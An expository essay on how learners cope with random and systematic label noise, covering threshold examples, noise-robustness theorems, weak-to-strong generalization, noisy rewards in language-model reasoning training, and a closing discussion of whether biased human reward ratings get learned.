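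Even noise that ignores the input can leave the best rule undetermined. Suppose that the correct label isn't fixed by the input, because two emails with the same visible features can differ in whether they are spam. The best classifier, known as the *Bayes classifier*, then gives each input whichever label is more often correct for it. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, assume that:

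- the chance of an error depends only on the correct label and not on the input;
- the overall share of each correct label is fixed;
- with two labels, the two error rates add up to less than one (they use a corresponding condition for more labels).

It has been proved that if the error rates are unknown, the noisy labels determine the best classifier only when there are exactly two labels and each is the true label for half the examples.

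An example shows how this can happen. A fifth of all emails are spam and a fifth contain a link, and three different supervisors would all produce the same labels:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B | Supervisor C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good emails labelled spam | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Spam labelled good | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| Emails with a link labelled spam | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Other emails labelled spam | 29% | 29% | 29% |
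| Emails with a link that are spam | 42% | 57% | 100% |

The student sees only the third and fourth rows. If A produced the labels, the student should treat emails with a link as good, and if B or C did, it should treat them as spam. More emails would improve its estimates of the 45% and the 29%, but it could never tell from them which supervisor it has.

Balanced labels are an exception because the student can find the best cutoff without knowing the error rates. Let α be the chance that the supervisor writes 1 when the correct label is 0, and β the chance of the opposite error. The best classifier answers 1 where the share of noisy 1s is above (1 + α − β)/2. If half of the correct labels are 1s, this cutoff equals the share of 1s in the whole noisy list, which the student can count. In a simulation by Bakshi and Maity, a method that uses this fact did as well as training on correct labels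 once it had 2,500 examples. When only 35% of the correct labels were 1s, a gap remained even with large samples. Bakshi and Maity add that the student can't check from the noisy labels whether the correct ones are balanced.

This doesn't contradict Angluin and Laird's result that a student can estimate an unknown noise rate, because they assumed that both labels have the same error rate and that some rule in the class is always correct. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) allows different error rates and needs only a weaker condition, *mutual irreducibility*, which means that neither class's distribution of inputs is a mixture that includes the other's. This holds, for example, if some inputs belong only to the first class and others only to the second. The student can then work out both error rates from the noisy labels. In the email example, a student who makes this assumption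 picks supervisor C and concludes that every email with a link is spam. If A produced the labels, 58% of those emails are good.

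## Locating the restriction in a large neural network

Unlike a student limited to thresholds, a large neural network can copy random flips. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that standard networks can fit purely random labels. The hypothesis class of such a network has a Rademacher complexity close to 1 on its training inputs, so the guarantee that worked for thresholds is useless here.

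Bounds based on the VC dimension have the same problem. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, prove such a bound and point out that it becomes vacuous when a network has more parameters than training examples, which is common. So if a restriction explains why networks can learn from noisy labels, it must be in how training chooses among the rules the network could represent.

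### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Networks learn from very noisy labels, at least when the noise is random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added α randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled image in a dataset. A random label could be any of the classes, including the right one. With ten classes and α = 100, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random.

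| Images | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy of the best network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, many classes) | 5 | 70% (correct class among its top five guesses) |

The added images were mostly repeats of the clean ones, so at α = 100 each image appeared about a hundred times with varying labels. The majority-vote student would do badly here, because chance variation among a hundred random votes easily hides one extra correct vote. By my estimate, the most common label would be right for only about one image in six. The network must have combined evidence from different images of the same digit. Rolnick and colleagues also tried putting the noisy labels on new images instead of repeats, with essentially identical results. The same explanation could therefore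 apply to Hinton's digits, which had only one label each.

The number of labels required fits the earlier theory surprisingly well. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Including noisy labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The correct label's lead over each wrong one is 1/(1 + α), so it fell from 1/11 to 1/51. If the number of labels required grows with the inverse square of the lead, the total should have risen by a factor of 21.5.

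Rolnick and colleagues offer cancellation as the explanation. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. The random labels in a batch push towards every class about equally, so their effects roughly cancel, while the correct labels all push the same way. For an infinitely large batch, the noise only adds a term that favors giving every class the same probability, which weakens the push towards the truth without redirecting it. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated this limit, accuracy did not fall as α increased.

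They also tested structured noise, using 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Some wrong labels were more common than others, for example the digits that a network most often confuses with the correct one. A parameter δ controlled the bias, from 0 (all wrong labels equally common) to 1 (the most common wrong label as common as the correct one). Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1.

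However, the noise in all these tests depended at most on the correct class and never on the image. A 4 might get the label 9 more often than the label 6, but a badly written 4 was no more likely to be mislabelled than a neat one. The correct label was also the most likely one in every setting but the last, where it tied. The experiments therefore included no systematic error, and people on an internet forum have since argued about how much they prove. A smaller caveat is that Rolnick and colleagues trained each network at four learning rates and reported the best result. They apparently chose it using correctly labelled test images, in which case some clean labels influenced the outcome.

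### Where the restriction went

The simplest networks did worst, but they should have done best if a small hypothesis class were what protected a student from noise. A perceptron, which has a single layer and can represent far fewer rules than the other networks, fell to 40% accuracy on MNIST at α = 100. The best network was convolutional, which means it applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.

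The restriction may lie partly in the *architecture*. A convolutional network easily learns rules about local shapes, and random labels don't follow shapes. It can still memorize an exception, but this takes more adjustment than learning a rule that covers thousands of images. *Regularization* has a similar effect. A common form adds a penalty for large weights, so the network fits an odd label only if the improvement outweighs the penalty. *Pretrained features* come from earlier training on other data. A model that already represents friendly and hostile reviews differently needs only a small change to separate them, but a large one to fit an arbitrary list of labels. *Early stopping* ends training before the network has fitted everything it could.

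None of these forbids a rule outright, so they are inductive biases only in the broader sense.

Early stopping is the easiest to work out exactly. We can write any set of labels as a sum of simple patterns over the inputs, called *directions*. For the numbers from 1 to 100, one direction might be "low on the left, high on the right" and another might alternate between neighboring numbers. Suppose the labels contain an amount y of some direction and the student's answers contain an amount c, which starts at zero. In a simple enough network, gradient descent on the squared error closes the gap at a rate λ that depends on how strongly the network's features express that direction:

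$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \lambda\,(y - c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c(t) = \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right) y.$$

Take one direction with λ = 1 and another with λ = 0.01.

| Training time t | Share fitted, λ = 1 | Share fitted, λ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 99% | 5% |
| 50 | 100% | 39% |
| 500 | 100% | 99% |

Random noise spreads evenly over all directions. Suppose there are a hundred directions, one fast and 99 slow, and the truth lies entirely in the fast one. A student that stops at t = 5 has learned 99% of the truth. It has also absorbed nearly all the noise in the fast direction, but that is only a hundredth of the total, measured by squared size. With the little it has absorbed from the slow directions, the share comes to about 1.2%. By t = 500 it has absorbed almost all the noise, and its fit to the labels has kept improving.

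An error in the fast direction passes through the filter unchanged. If the true amount there is 1 and the supervisor's labels consistently show 0.7, the student approaches 0.7 as quickly as it would have approached 1. The supervisor who always writes 0 from 51 to 70 makes this kind of error. The labels form a clean step at 71, which is about as easy to learn as a step at 51, so stopping early does little to remove the error.

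Evidence suggests that real networks behave roughly like this under random noise. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that networks learn clean patterns before they memorize noisy labels. Tänzer and colleagues later saw the language model BERT, trained on noisy data, go through three phases that they named fitting, settling and memorization.

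### A small supervisor and a much larger student

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, apply the filter to a supervisor that is itself a network. In their setup:

- Both networks have two layers. The first is random and stays fixed, and training changes only the weights that combine its units.
- The supervisor has few units. It trains on unlimited correct answers until no other weights would do better, so its remaining errors come only from having too few units.
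- The student has far more units (infinitely many in the main proofs) and trains only on the supervisor's answers.

The answers are real numbers, and the error L is the average squared distance from the truth. After training for a time t, the student's answers are

$$f_t = \sum_{k} \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right) a_k\, e_k,$$

where e_k is the k-th direction, a_k is how much of it the supervisor's answers contain, and the directions run from fastest to slowest.

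The main theorem assumes that the truth lies entirely in the first K directions. Each of the supervisor's few random units mixes fast and slow directions, so the supervisor can't approximate the truth without also including some component in the slow directions, all of which is error. If λ_K is much larger than the next rate, training can stop after the student has learned the first K directions and before it has learned much of the others. Most of the proof shows that the supervisor's error lies mainly in the slow directions.

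For networks with ReLU units, a standard type, the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's approaches zero as the supervisor gets more units, so the PGR approaches 1. For one family of linear networks, the student's error is roughly the square of the supervisor's or smaller. In a simulation with ReLU units, supervisors with 16 to 256 units trained a student with 16,384. When training stopped at the best time, the student's error was about the supervisor's error to the power 1.85. Students that trained for too long copied the supervisor, including its mistakes.

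So a student can outdo its supervisor even if it has no pretraining and is large enough to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The information missing from the labels comes from the assumption that the truth lies in the directions the student learns fastest. If the truth lay in a direction the student learns slowly, early stopping would filter it out. Finding the best stopping time in the simulation also required the true answers, which a real student wouldn't have.

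Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the improvement. Scale the truth so that always answering 0 has an error of 1. Then for any stopping time,

$$L_{\text{student}} \;\geq\; \frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2}{4} \;\geq\; \frac{3}{4}L^2,$$

where L is the supervisor's error.

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.034 |
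| 0.1 | 0.009 |

A student can be far better than its supervisor if the supervisor is good, but not if the supervisor has learned almost nothing. For a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's answers, a slightly weaker limit of L²/4 holds however long the chain is.

This limit doesn't conflict with Angluin and Laird's result that a student can learn the exact rule from labels that are wrong 45% of the time, because random flips don't meet its conditions. The general version of the limit assumes that shrinking the supervisor's answers towards zero would not bring them closer to the truth, which is the case for a fully trained supervisor. It also assumes that shrinking the student's answers would not bring them closer to the supervisor's. Randomly flipped labels don't meet the first condition. If we write the labels as +1 and −1 and flip 20% of them, their mean squared error is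 0.8, and multiplying them all by 0.6 reduces it to 0.64. The limit applies to a supervisor whose errors are a fixed function of the input, as another model's errors usually are.

I'd be careful about applying the numbers to large models. The limit is for squared error, and its main version covers networks that train only their last layer. Medvedev and colleagues note that the PGR in Burns and colleagues' language experiments ranged from 20% to 80%, without getting close to 100%.

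### Fitting every label and still generalizing

Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because a student can sometimes match every wrong label and still learn the true rule. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove this in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* for a student that fits all of its supervisor's labels exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so.

In their model, the correct label is the sign of one hidden feature. The student has many more features than labels, and a small group of *favored* features, which includes the hidden one, vary much more than the others. The supervisor has only some of these features, and its favored ones stand out less. It trains on n correct labels, which are too few, and its accuracy approaches 50% as n grows. The supervisor then labels a larger set of new examples for the student. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if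 this set is large enough, and 50% if it is too small.

To match a wrong label, the student can put tiny weights on a huge number of unfavored features. On a new input these contributions mostly cancel. The hidden feature has only a slight connection to each of the supervisor's labels, but the connection always points the same way, so its weight builds up. Wu and Sahai call the part of the student's score that comes from the truth *survival* and the rest *contamination*. If the ratio of the two is λ (a different quantity from the learning rates above), then

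$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda).$$

A ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

The student in this model can represent the supervisor's rule exactly, so we can't say that the errors are outside its class. Its advantage is that its features pick out the truth more strongly than the supervisor's do. If both have the same features, the student fails whenever the supervisor does. The proof also requires that the features follow a bell curve, that the hidden feature line up exactly with one of the favored ones, and that the number of weak labels stay below a limit. Wu and Sahai expect a student that trains by gradient descent to start imitating its supervisor once it has far more labels than features. More labels could therefore eventually do harm here, whereas under random noise they always help.

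A nearly random supervisor can produce a nearly perfect student here, even though Medvedev and colleagues' limit seems to rule this out. I think this is mainly because the two results measure error differently. Suppose the truth is x and the student answers 0.01x plus noise a tenth of that size. The student's squared error is about 0.98, which is terrible, but the sign of its answer is right 97% of the time. A yes-or-no task can therefore be much easier to learn from a poor supervisor than a task that needs a quantity.

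Real networks that fit every label often do worse than this. Kaplun and colleagues build on an observation by Nakkiran and Bansal, who trained networks on images in which 20% of the cats were labelled "dog". The correct label was still the most likely one for any cat, so a student that followed the majority would get all the cats right. Networks trained until they fit every training label instead labelled up to 20% of new cats as dogs. Kaplun and colleagues say that such a network behaves like a *sampler*, since its answer to a new input resembles a random draw from the labels that similar inputs received. The simplest sampler copies the label of the nearest training example. They prove that a sampler's error rate on new inputs is close to the noise rate of its labels, so it is only about as accurate as its supervisor.

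But the noise in a sampler's answers almost disappeared when Kaplun and colleagues let ten such networks vote. Each network had presumably picked up the errors in a slightly different way, so the vote worked like repeated labels with independent errors. Voting wouldn't remove a systematic error, because all ten networks would learn it.

Wu and Sahai's theorem and the cat experiment both concern students that fit every label, but they differ in how far each wrong label affects new inputs. In the theorem, the student spreads the correction so thinly that it hardly matters elsewhere. In the image networks, one mislabelled cat seems to affect the answers for other cats. For a real network I would give more weight to the experiment, since the theorem relies on idealized features and holds as the number of examples goes to infinity. The experiment is also relevant to Hinton's digit network. If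 that network had behaved as a sampler, it would have mislabelled about half of the new digits, so its training must have left much of the noise unlearned.

### Wrong labels in language-model training

Language models start with much more learned from earlier training than the image networks did. *Fine-tuning* means training such a model further on a particular task. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* studies models fine-tuned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a given share of the training labels flipped.

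| | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the labels | 100% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, all three models were over 90% accurate. If we take each model's accuracy without flips as the ceiling, GPT-2's PGR there was about 0.95. With 40% flipped, Llama-2 was still 25 points more accurate than its labels. Qwen2 was slightly less accurate than its labels and well below the 70% it had scored before any fine-tuning. (Llama-2's score at 30% is higher than its score with no flips, so single figures in the table may be off by several points.)

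Size doesn't explain the order, since Qwen2 did worse than the smaller GPT-2. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain it either. Fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's weights, while the two larger models were trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Kim and colleagues had found LoRA and similar methods generally more robust to noise, and thought this was because they limit how much a model can memorize. But with 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 trained with LoRA scored 73.9%, about the same as with full fine-tuning.

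Other recent work studies *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a common way to train models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program rewards each one whose final answer matches a stored answer, which serves as the label and may be wrong. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) finds that tolerance for wrong answers depends heavily on earlier training. Qwen models, which had already trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving on mathematics and science problems under noisy rewards. Llama models on mathematics, and Qwen models on graph puzzles that are rare in their training data, got clearly worse once half of the answers were wrong. Llama models also reached high training rewards faster than Qwen models, but they did so by memorizing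 answers without sound reasoning.

A comparison between two families of models can't show the cause, because they differ in many ways. Rahman and colleagues therefore changed a Llama model's earlier training, giving it more mathematical text and then fine-tuning it on worked-out reasoning. The model then generalized under noisy rewards, where it had failed before. The fine-tuning was necessary, while the extra text only strengthened its effect. This is the most direct evidence here that earlier training can supply what the noisy labels lack.

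Earlier training can also make some errors more harmful. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong answers that the model might produce (*active*) from those it never would (*inactive*). If the stored answer is one the model never gives, no solution gets a reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model sometimes gives the stored wrong answer, training rewards that answer and makes it more likely.

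| Share of wrong answers | Average score, inactive | Average score, active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

These are averages over six mathematics tests for a Qwen model that scored 24.8% before the training. With 90% inactive errors it still improved by more than 11 points, apparently by learning from the 80 correctly labelled problems among its 800. With 90% active errors it scored lower than before the training. Errors that a model already tends to make act like errors in the fast direction, because the training has so little to change. Yang and colleagues also saw the pattern that makes early stopping useful. The model at first improved as fast on the wrongly labelled problems as on the others, and the two groups diverged only later.

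Some studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one of the datasets behind this claim and found that about 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognized a correct answer in a different format. After they removed the correct answers, a model trained on the remaining wrong ones scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than a model trained on correct answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

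Zhu and Kang also tested five improved training algorithms, including one that corrects rewards for a known noise rate, much as Kearns's method corrects averages. When half the answers were wrong, none did noticeably better than the standard algorithm. The correction assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also describes reward noise with two numbers, the rates of false positives and false negatives, but adds that labels from AI models can contain systematic biases as well as random noise.

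To study errors that people had actually made, Zhu and Kang used a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and found mistakes in 372. Across five models, accuracy was 5–12% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. These mistakes come from ambiguous questions and from database details that the annotators missed, so some questions are much more likely than others to have a wrong answer.

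## Working out what happens when errors depend on the input

The formula for a rule's disagreement rate, η + (1 − 2η)d, assumes that the supervisor errs equally often on every input, but most supervisors probably don't. Im and Grigas give the example of a blurred photograph, which people mislabel more easily than a sharp one. A small change to the formula covers such cases.

Take a single input x, where the supervisor's label is wrong with probability η(x). If a rule h is right about x, it contradicts the label with probability η(x). If h is wrong about x, it contradicts the label with probability 1 − η(x), which is η(x) plus an extra 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

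$$\Pr[h(x)\neq \tilde y] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\eta(x)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-2\eta(x))\cdot \mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq f(x)\}\big].$$

Here ỹ is the supervisor's label, f is the true rule, and **1**{…} equals 1 on inputs where h differs from f and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the supervisor's overall error rate, which is the same for every rule, so only the second term differs between rules.

For the hundred numbers, each number on which a rule departs from the truth changes its disagreement rate by 1 − 2η(x) percentage points:

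| Chance of a wrong label at a number | Effect of departing from the truth there |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | +1 point |
| 15% | +0.7 |
| 40% | +0.2 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 |
| 100% | −1 |

A rule that disagrees with the true rule at x fits the labels there worse if η(x) is below one half, and better if η(x) is above one half.

### Errors that vary but stay below one half

The supervisor in the earlier example mislabels the numbers from 41 to 60, the hard ones, with probability 40% and all the others with probability 15%. In the long run, the true threshold, 51, contradicts 20% of the labels. Threshold 55 disagrees with the true threshold on four hard numbers, each of which adds 0.2 percentage points, so it contradicts 20.8%. Threshold 71 disagrees on ten hard numbers and ten easier ones, which add 2 and 7 points, so it contradicts 29%. The true threshold fits best whenever the error probability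 η(x) is below one half everywhere, because every disagreement with it then adds contradicted labels.

In what learning theorists call *Massart noise*, the error rate can vary with the input in any way, as long as it never exceeds some bound below one half. Sloan's adversary has probability η of getting a chance to change each label, and may decline it. If that decision depends only on the input, the result is Massart noise.

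The student does need more labels. Angluin and Laird's proof used a gap of at least ε(1 − 2η) between a bad rule and the true one. With varying noise, the gap is at least ε(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest error rate at any input, and the rest of the proof still holds. For this supervisor η_max is 0.4, so the bound rises from about 18,500 labels to about 166,000, even though the overall error rate is still 20%. Threshold 56 has the smallest gap the proof allows. It is wrong on five numbers, but it contradicts only one percentage point more of the labels than 51 does, because the supervisor errs most often on the numbers that distinguish 51 from its neighbours.

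Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general version in which the correct label itself can be uncertain, as with the emails that look alike but aren't all spam. They assume the chance of a flip depends on the input but not on the correct label, and stays below one half. The best possible classifier is then the same for the noisy labels as for the correct ones. A student's excess error on the correct labels is at most its excess disagreement with the noisy ones, divided by 1 − 2η_max. With η_max = 0.4, a student within one point of the lowest possible disagreement rate is within five points of the best possible accuracy, and threshold 56 is exactly at that limit.

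However, this result applies when the student can choose any rule, and Menon and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a restricted class of rules. It can fail for thresholds. Suppose again that the correct label is 1 only from 40 to 60, so that the best threshold is 101. Suppose also that the supervisor labels everything up to 60 correctly but mislabels each number from 61 to 100 with probability 40%. Threshold 101 loses a full point for each of its 21 mistakes. Threshold 40 is wrong on all 40 numbers above 60, but it loses only 0.2 points for each, or 8 points in total. The student therefore chooses 40 and is 60% accurate, while its supervisor is 84% accurate.

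Realizability matters more when the error rate varies with the input than when it is constant. If the true rule is not among those the student can choose, uneven errors may lead the student to prefer a rule much worse than the best available one, because the worse rule's mistakes happen to fall where the labels are least reliable. This can happen even if no input is mislabeled more than 40% of the time.

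The result also depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which puts the cutoff at one half, the only cutoff that the flipped labels don't move. Suppose a clinic wants to flag every patient with more than a 20% chance of a disease, because missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of the labels in a group of patients are flipped, the formula that Menon and colleagues derive raises the cutoff to a 26% chance of a positive noisy label. If 40% are flipped, the cutoff rises to 44%. The student can't set these cutoffs without knowing the error rate for each group.

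### Two supervisors who each mislabel twenty numbers

Now suppose two supervisors each mislabel 20 of the hundred numbers every time. One is the earlier supervisor who uses the threshold 71 and so mislabels 51 to 70. The other mislabels only the multiples of 5.

With the threshold-71 supervisor, the true rule contradicts 20% of the labels. The rule 71 differs from the true rule on 20 numbers, and each difference lowers its disagreement rate by one percentage point, so it contradicts none. The true rule matches every label until a number from 51 to 70 appears. The chance that none has appeared is about 1% after 20 labels and about one in 70,000 after 50. After about 370 labels, the student has at least a 95% chance of having seen both 70 and 71, which leaves 71 as the only threshold that fits. More data makes the student more confident in the wrong rule. If it used Angluin and Laird's method,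 which estimates the noise rate from the lowest disagreement rate in the class, it would conclude that its supervisor never makes mistakes.

The supervisor who errs on multiples of 5 does much less harm. A wrong threshold misclassifies an unbroken run of numbers next to the true cutoff, and most numbers in any long run aren't multiples of 5. Threshold 56, for instance, matches the supervisor's label at 55 but contradicts the labels at 51, 52, 53 and 54. The only change that improves agreement with the labels is moving the threshold from 51 to 50, because the supervisor always labels 50 as a 1. The student ends up with threshold 50, which contradicts 19% of the labels but misclassifies only the number 50.

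This student is 99% accurate, but only because it can't express "multiple of 5". Suppose we expand the class so that the student can choose any threshold and optionally reverse the answer on every multiple of 5. The rule "51, reversed on multiples of 5" now matches every label, so the student copies all 20 errors.

| Supervisor | Rules available | Best-fitting rule | Labels it contradicts | Student's accuracy |
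| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips, 20% | Either class | 51 | 20% | 100% |
| Always uses threshold 71 | Thresholds | 71 | 0% | 80% |
| Wrong on multiples of 5 | Thresholds | 50 | 19% | 99% |
| Wrong on multiples of 5 | Thresholds, with optional reversal | 51, reversed | 0% | 80% |

The difference depends on whether the student can represent the pattern of the errors. Realizability can't explain it, because the true rule was available to the student in every row. The size of the class can't explain it either, because the extra feature only doubles the number of rules to 202, which raises Angluin and Laird's bound by about 8%.

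By the formula, a rule h fits the labels better than the true rule does if the supervisor's average error rate over the inputs where the two rules differ is above one half. It fits worse if that average is below one half, and equally well if it is exactly one half. The true rule therefore fits best, possibly in a tie, if and only if no rule in the class differs from it on a set of inputs where the supervisor is usually wrong. Constant noise and Massart noise meet this condition for any class, because no set of inputs has an average error rate above one half. An unrestricted student can choose a rule that differs from the true one on any single number, so it needs η(x) to be below one half at every number. A student limited to thresholds can tolerate many errors that would defeat an unrestricted one.

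A large neural network has preferences among rules instead of a fixed list, and these preferences protect it from copying systematic errors only until it has seen enough labels. Suppose the student can use the feature "multiple of 5" but treats using it as equivalent to contradicting 100 labels. After 200 labels, the best plain threshold contradicts about 38 of them, so the student keeps it. After 1,000 labels, the threshold contradicts about 190, so the student switches to the rule with the feature and copies the supervisor's 20 errors. A longer list of rules would have helped with random flips, but here the student was better off with the shorter one, for much the same reason that early stopping helps a network that learns the errors more slowly than the truth.

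Sometimes the labels still show how to rank the inputs correctly, even when some inputs usually get the wrong label. Suppose a supervisor mislabels the numbers from 51 to 60 with probability 60% and all the others with probability 10%. The share of 1s is then 10% up to 50, 40% from 51 to 60, and 90% from 61 upward. A student that picks the best-fitting threshold chooses 61. But a student that ranks the numbers by their share of 1s puts every number whose correct label is 1 above every number whose correct label is 0, and only needs to find the cutoff. Menon and colleagues prove that this ranking stays correct for a broad family of errors, including some with different rates for the two labels. Roughly, the errors must be most common near the true cutoff and must not favour one label in a way that changes the order. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation, since people make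 more mistakes on harder cases. Ranking doesn't help with the threshold-71 supervisor, who gives both 60 and 40 a 0 every time.

### How far wrong the best-fitting student can be

There is a limit to how much damage any errors can do to a student whose class contains the true rule. Whenever the student's rule h and the true rule f give different answers, the label contradicts exactly one of them, because there are only two possible labels. Writing $\bar\eta$ for the supervisor's overall error rate, we get

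$$\Pr[h\neq f]\;\leq\;\Pr[h\neq\tilde y]+\Pr[f\neq\tilde y]\;\leq\;2\bar\eta.$$

The second step holds because the true rule contradicts a share $\bar\eta$ of the labels, and the student chose h because it contradicts no more of them than any other rule, including the true one. These are long-run rates. If the rates observed in a finite list can differ from these by up to s, the limit becomes $2\bar\eta + 2s$. If the class doesn't contain the true rule, we add the true error of its best rule to the limit.

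The proof holds for any kind of error, even systematic or malicious ones. A supervisor who is wrong 1% of the time will still produce a student who is at least 98% accurate in the long run. If the supervisor is wrong 25% of the time or more, the guaranteed accuracy is no better than guessing.

The factor of two means that a student can be less accurate than its supervisor, and this can happen with thresholds. Suppose the supervisor writes 0 for every number from 70 to 90 and labels everything else correctly, so it mislabels 21 numbers. The true threshold, 51, contradicts those 21 labels. Threshold 91 contradicts only the 19 labels from 51 to 69, and no other threshold contradicts fewer. The student therefore chooses 91 and is wrong about all 40 numbers from 51 to 90, just under the limit of 42. It has copied the supervisor's 21 errors and added 19 of its own on numbers that the supervisor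 labelled correctly. A student not restricted to thresholds would have made only the 21 errors. The restriction, which helped the student overcome random flips, here makes it spread a systematic error to neighbouring inputs.

Im and Grigas prove a lower bound on the error of any learning method. They let the rate of label errors depend on both the input and the correct label, and they assume that the two labels' error rates at any input add up to at most ρ, where ρ is below 1. For any method and any number of training labels, there is some case in which the student's expected error exceeds the best classifier's by at least ρ/16.

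Their hard case has only three inputs. One is always a 1 and another is always a 0, so the student has some perfectly clear examples. The third is uncertain. With ρ = 0.4, there are two possibilities for it:

- its correct label is 1 in 62.5% of cases, and the supervisor mislabels a fifth of the 1s as 0s;
- its correct label is 1 in 37.5% of cases, and the supervisor mislabels a fifth of the 0s as 1s.

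Under both possibilities, exactly half of the supervisor's labels for that input are 1s. The best answer is 1 under the first possibility and 0 under the second, and the student cannot tell from any list of noisy labels which possibility is true. A wrong guess lowers accuracy on that input by 25 points. The theorem's guaranteed loss is much smaller, 2.5 points overall.

This is consistent with the positive results for Massart noise, because the hard case requires both that the correct label be uncertain and that the supervisor's error rate differ between the two labels. If each input has one correct label and the supervisor gives it more than half the time, the label given most often is the correct one. Im and Grigas point out that the unavoidable error disappears in the setting that Menon and colleagues studied, where both labels have the same error rate at each input.

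They also show that a student who picks the best-fitting rule has an excess error of at most 3ρ in the long run. Since both limits grow in proportion to ρ, they conclude that more sophisticated methods aren't needed unless one makes further assumptions. This seems a little strong, because the two limits differ by a factor of 48, so a more sophisticated method could be far more accurate without violating either. At ρ = 0.4, the upper limit is 120%, which rules out nothing.

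### The dispute about human raters

In these terms, Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" is a claim about the sign of 1 − 2η(x). *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes a passage in which he treats these errors as a fact about the raters that no choice of learner can change.

"Compactly describable" corresponds to the condition that the student can represent the pattern, as with "multiple of 5". But the wording omits the condition that the errors be in the majority. The supervisor who mislabels 41 to 60 with probability 40% also makes regular, predictable errors that can be described in one line, yet a student with enough labels still learns the true threshold. The claim is correct for inputs on which the raters' usual answer is wrong. One speaker in the dialogue reads it this way, saying that approximately correct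 ratings would be fine and that the trouble comes from ratings that are spectacularly far off for some kinds of input.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional conversation about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist answers this worry with the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues. The optimist asks why, if networks can learn from such noisy labels, biased human ratings shouldn't cause a small loss of performance instead of a catastrophe.

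A critic of Yudkowsky's claim made a similar argument in the online discussion, adding that the networks did well even when the wrong labels were skewed towards easily confused digits. A defender replied that the correct label had always been at least as common as any other. When the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. The defender expected that the network would have learned the wrong label if it had been more common than the correct one.

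Judging this exchange requires the formula for more than two labels. When a rule gives a wrong answer at some input, its expected rate of disagreement with the labels there exceeds the true rule's by the share of labels that are correct minus the share that match the wrong answer. With two labels this is (1 − η) − η, as before. With ten, the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one, even if it falls short of a majority. At twenty uniformly random labels per clean one, about 14.3% of the labels for a digit are correct and each wrong digit gets about 9.5%, a lead of nearly 5 points. If the correct label ties with one wrong label, a student can do no better than choose between the two, which would make it right about half the time.

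The defender is therefore right that the experiments don't test cases where the most common label is wrong. They do count against a broader reading of Yudkowsky's claim, that a network learns any regular error in its labels. A network could easily represent a rule like "call every 4 a 9", but it mostly didn't learn such rules because they would have fitted the labels less well than the true rule did.

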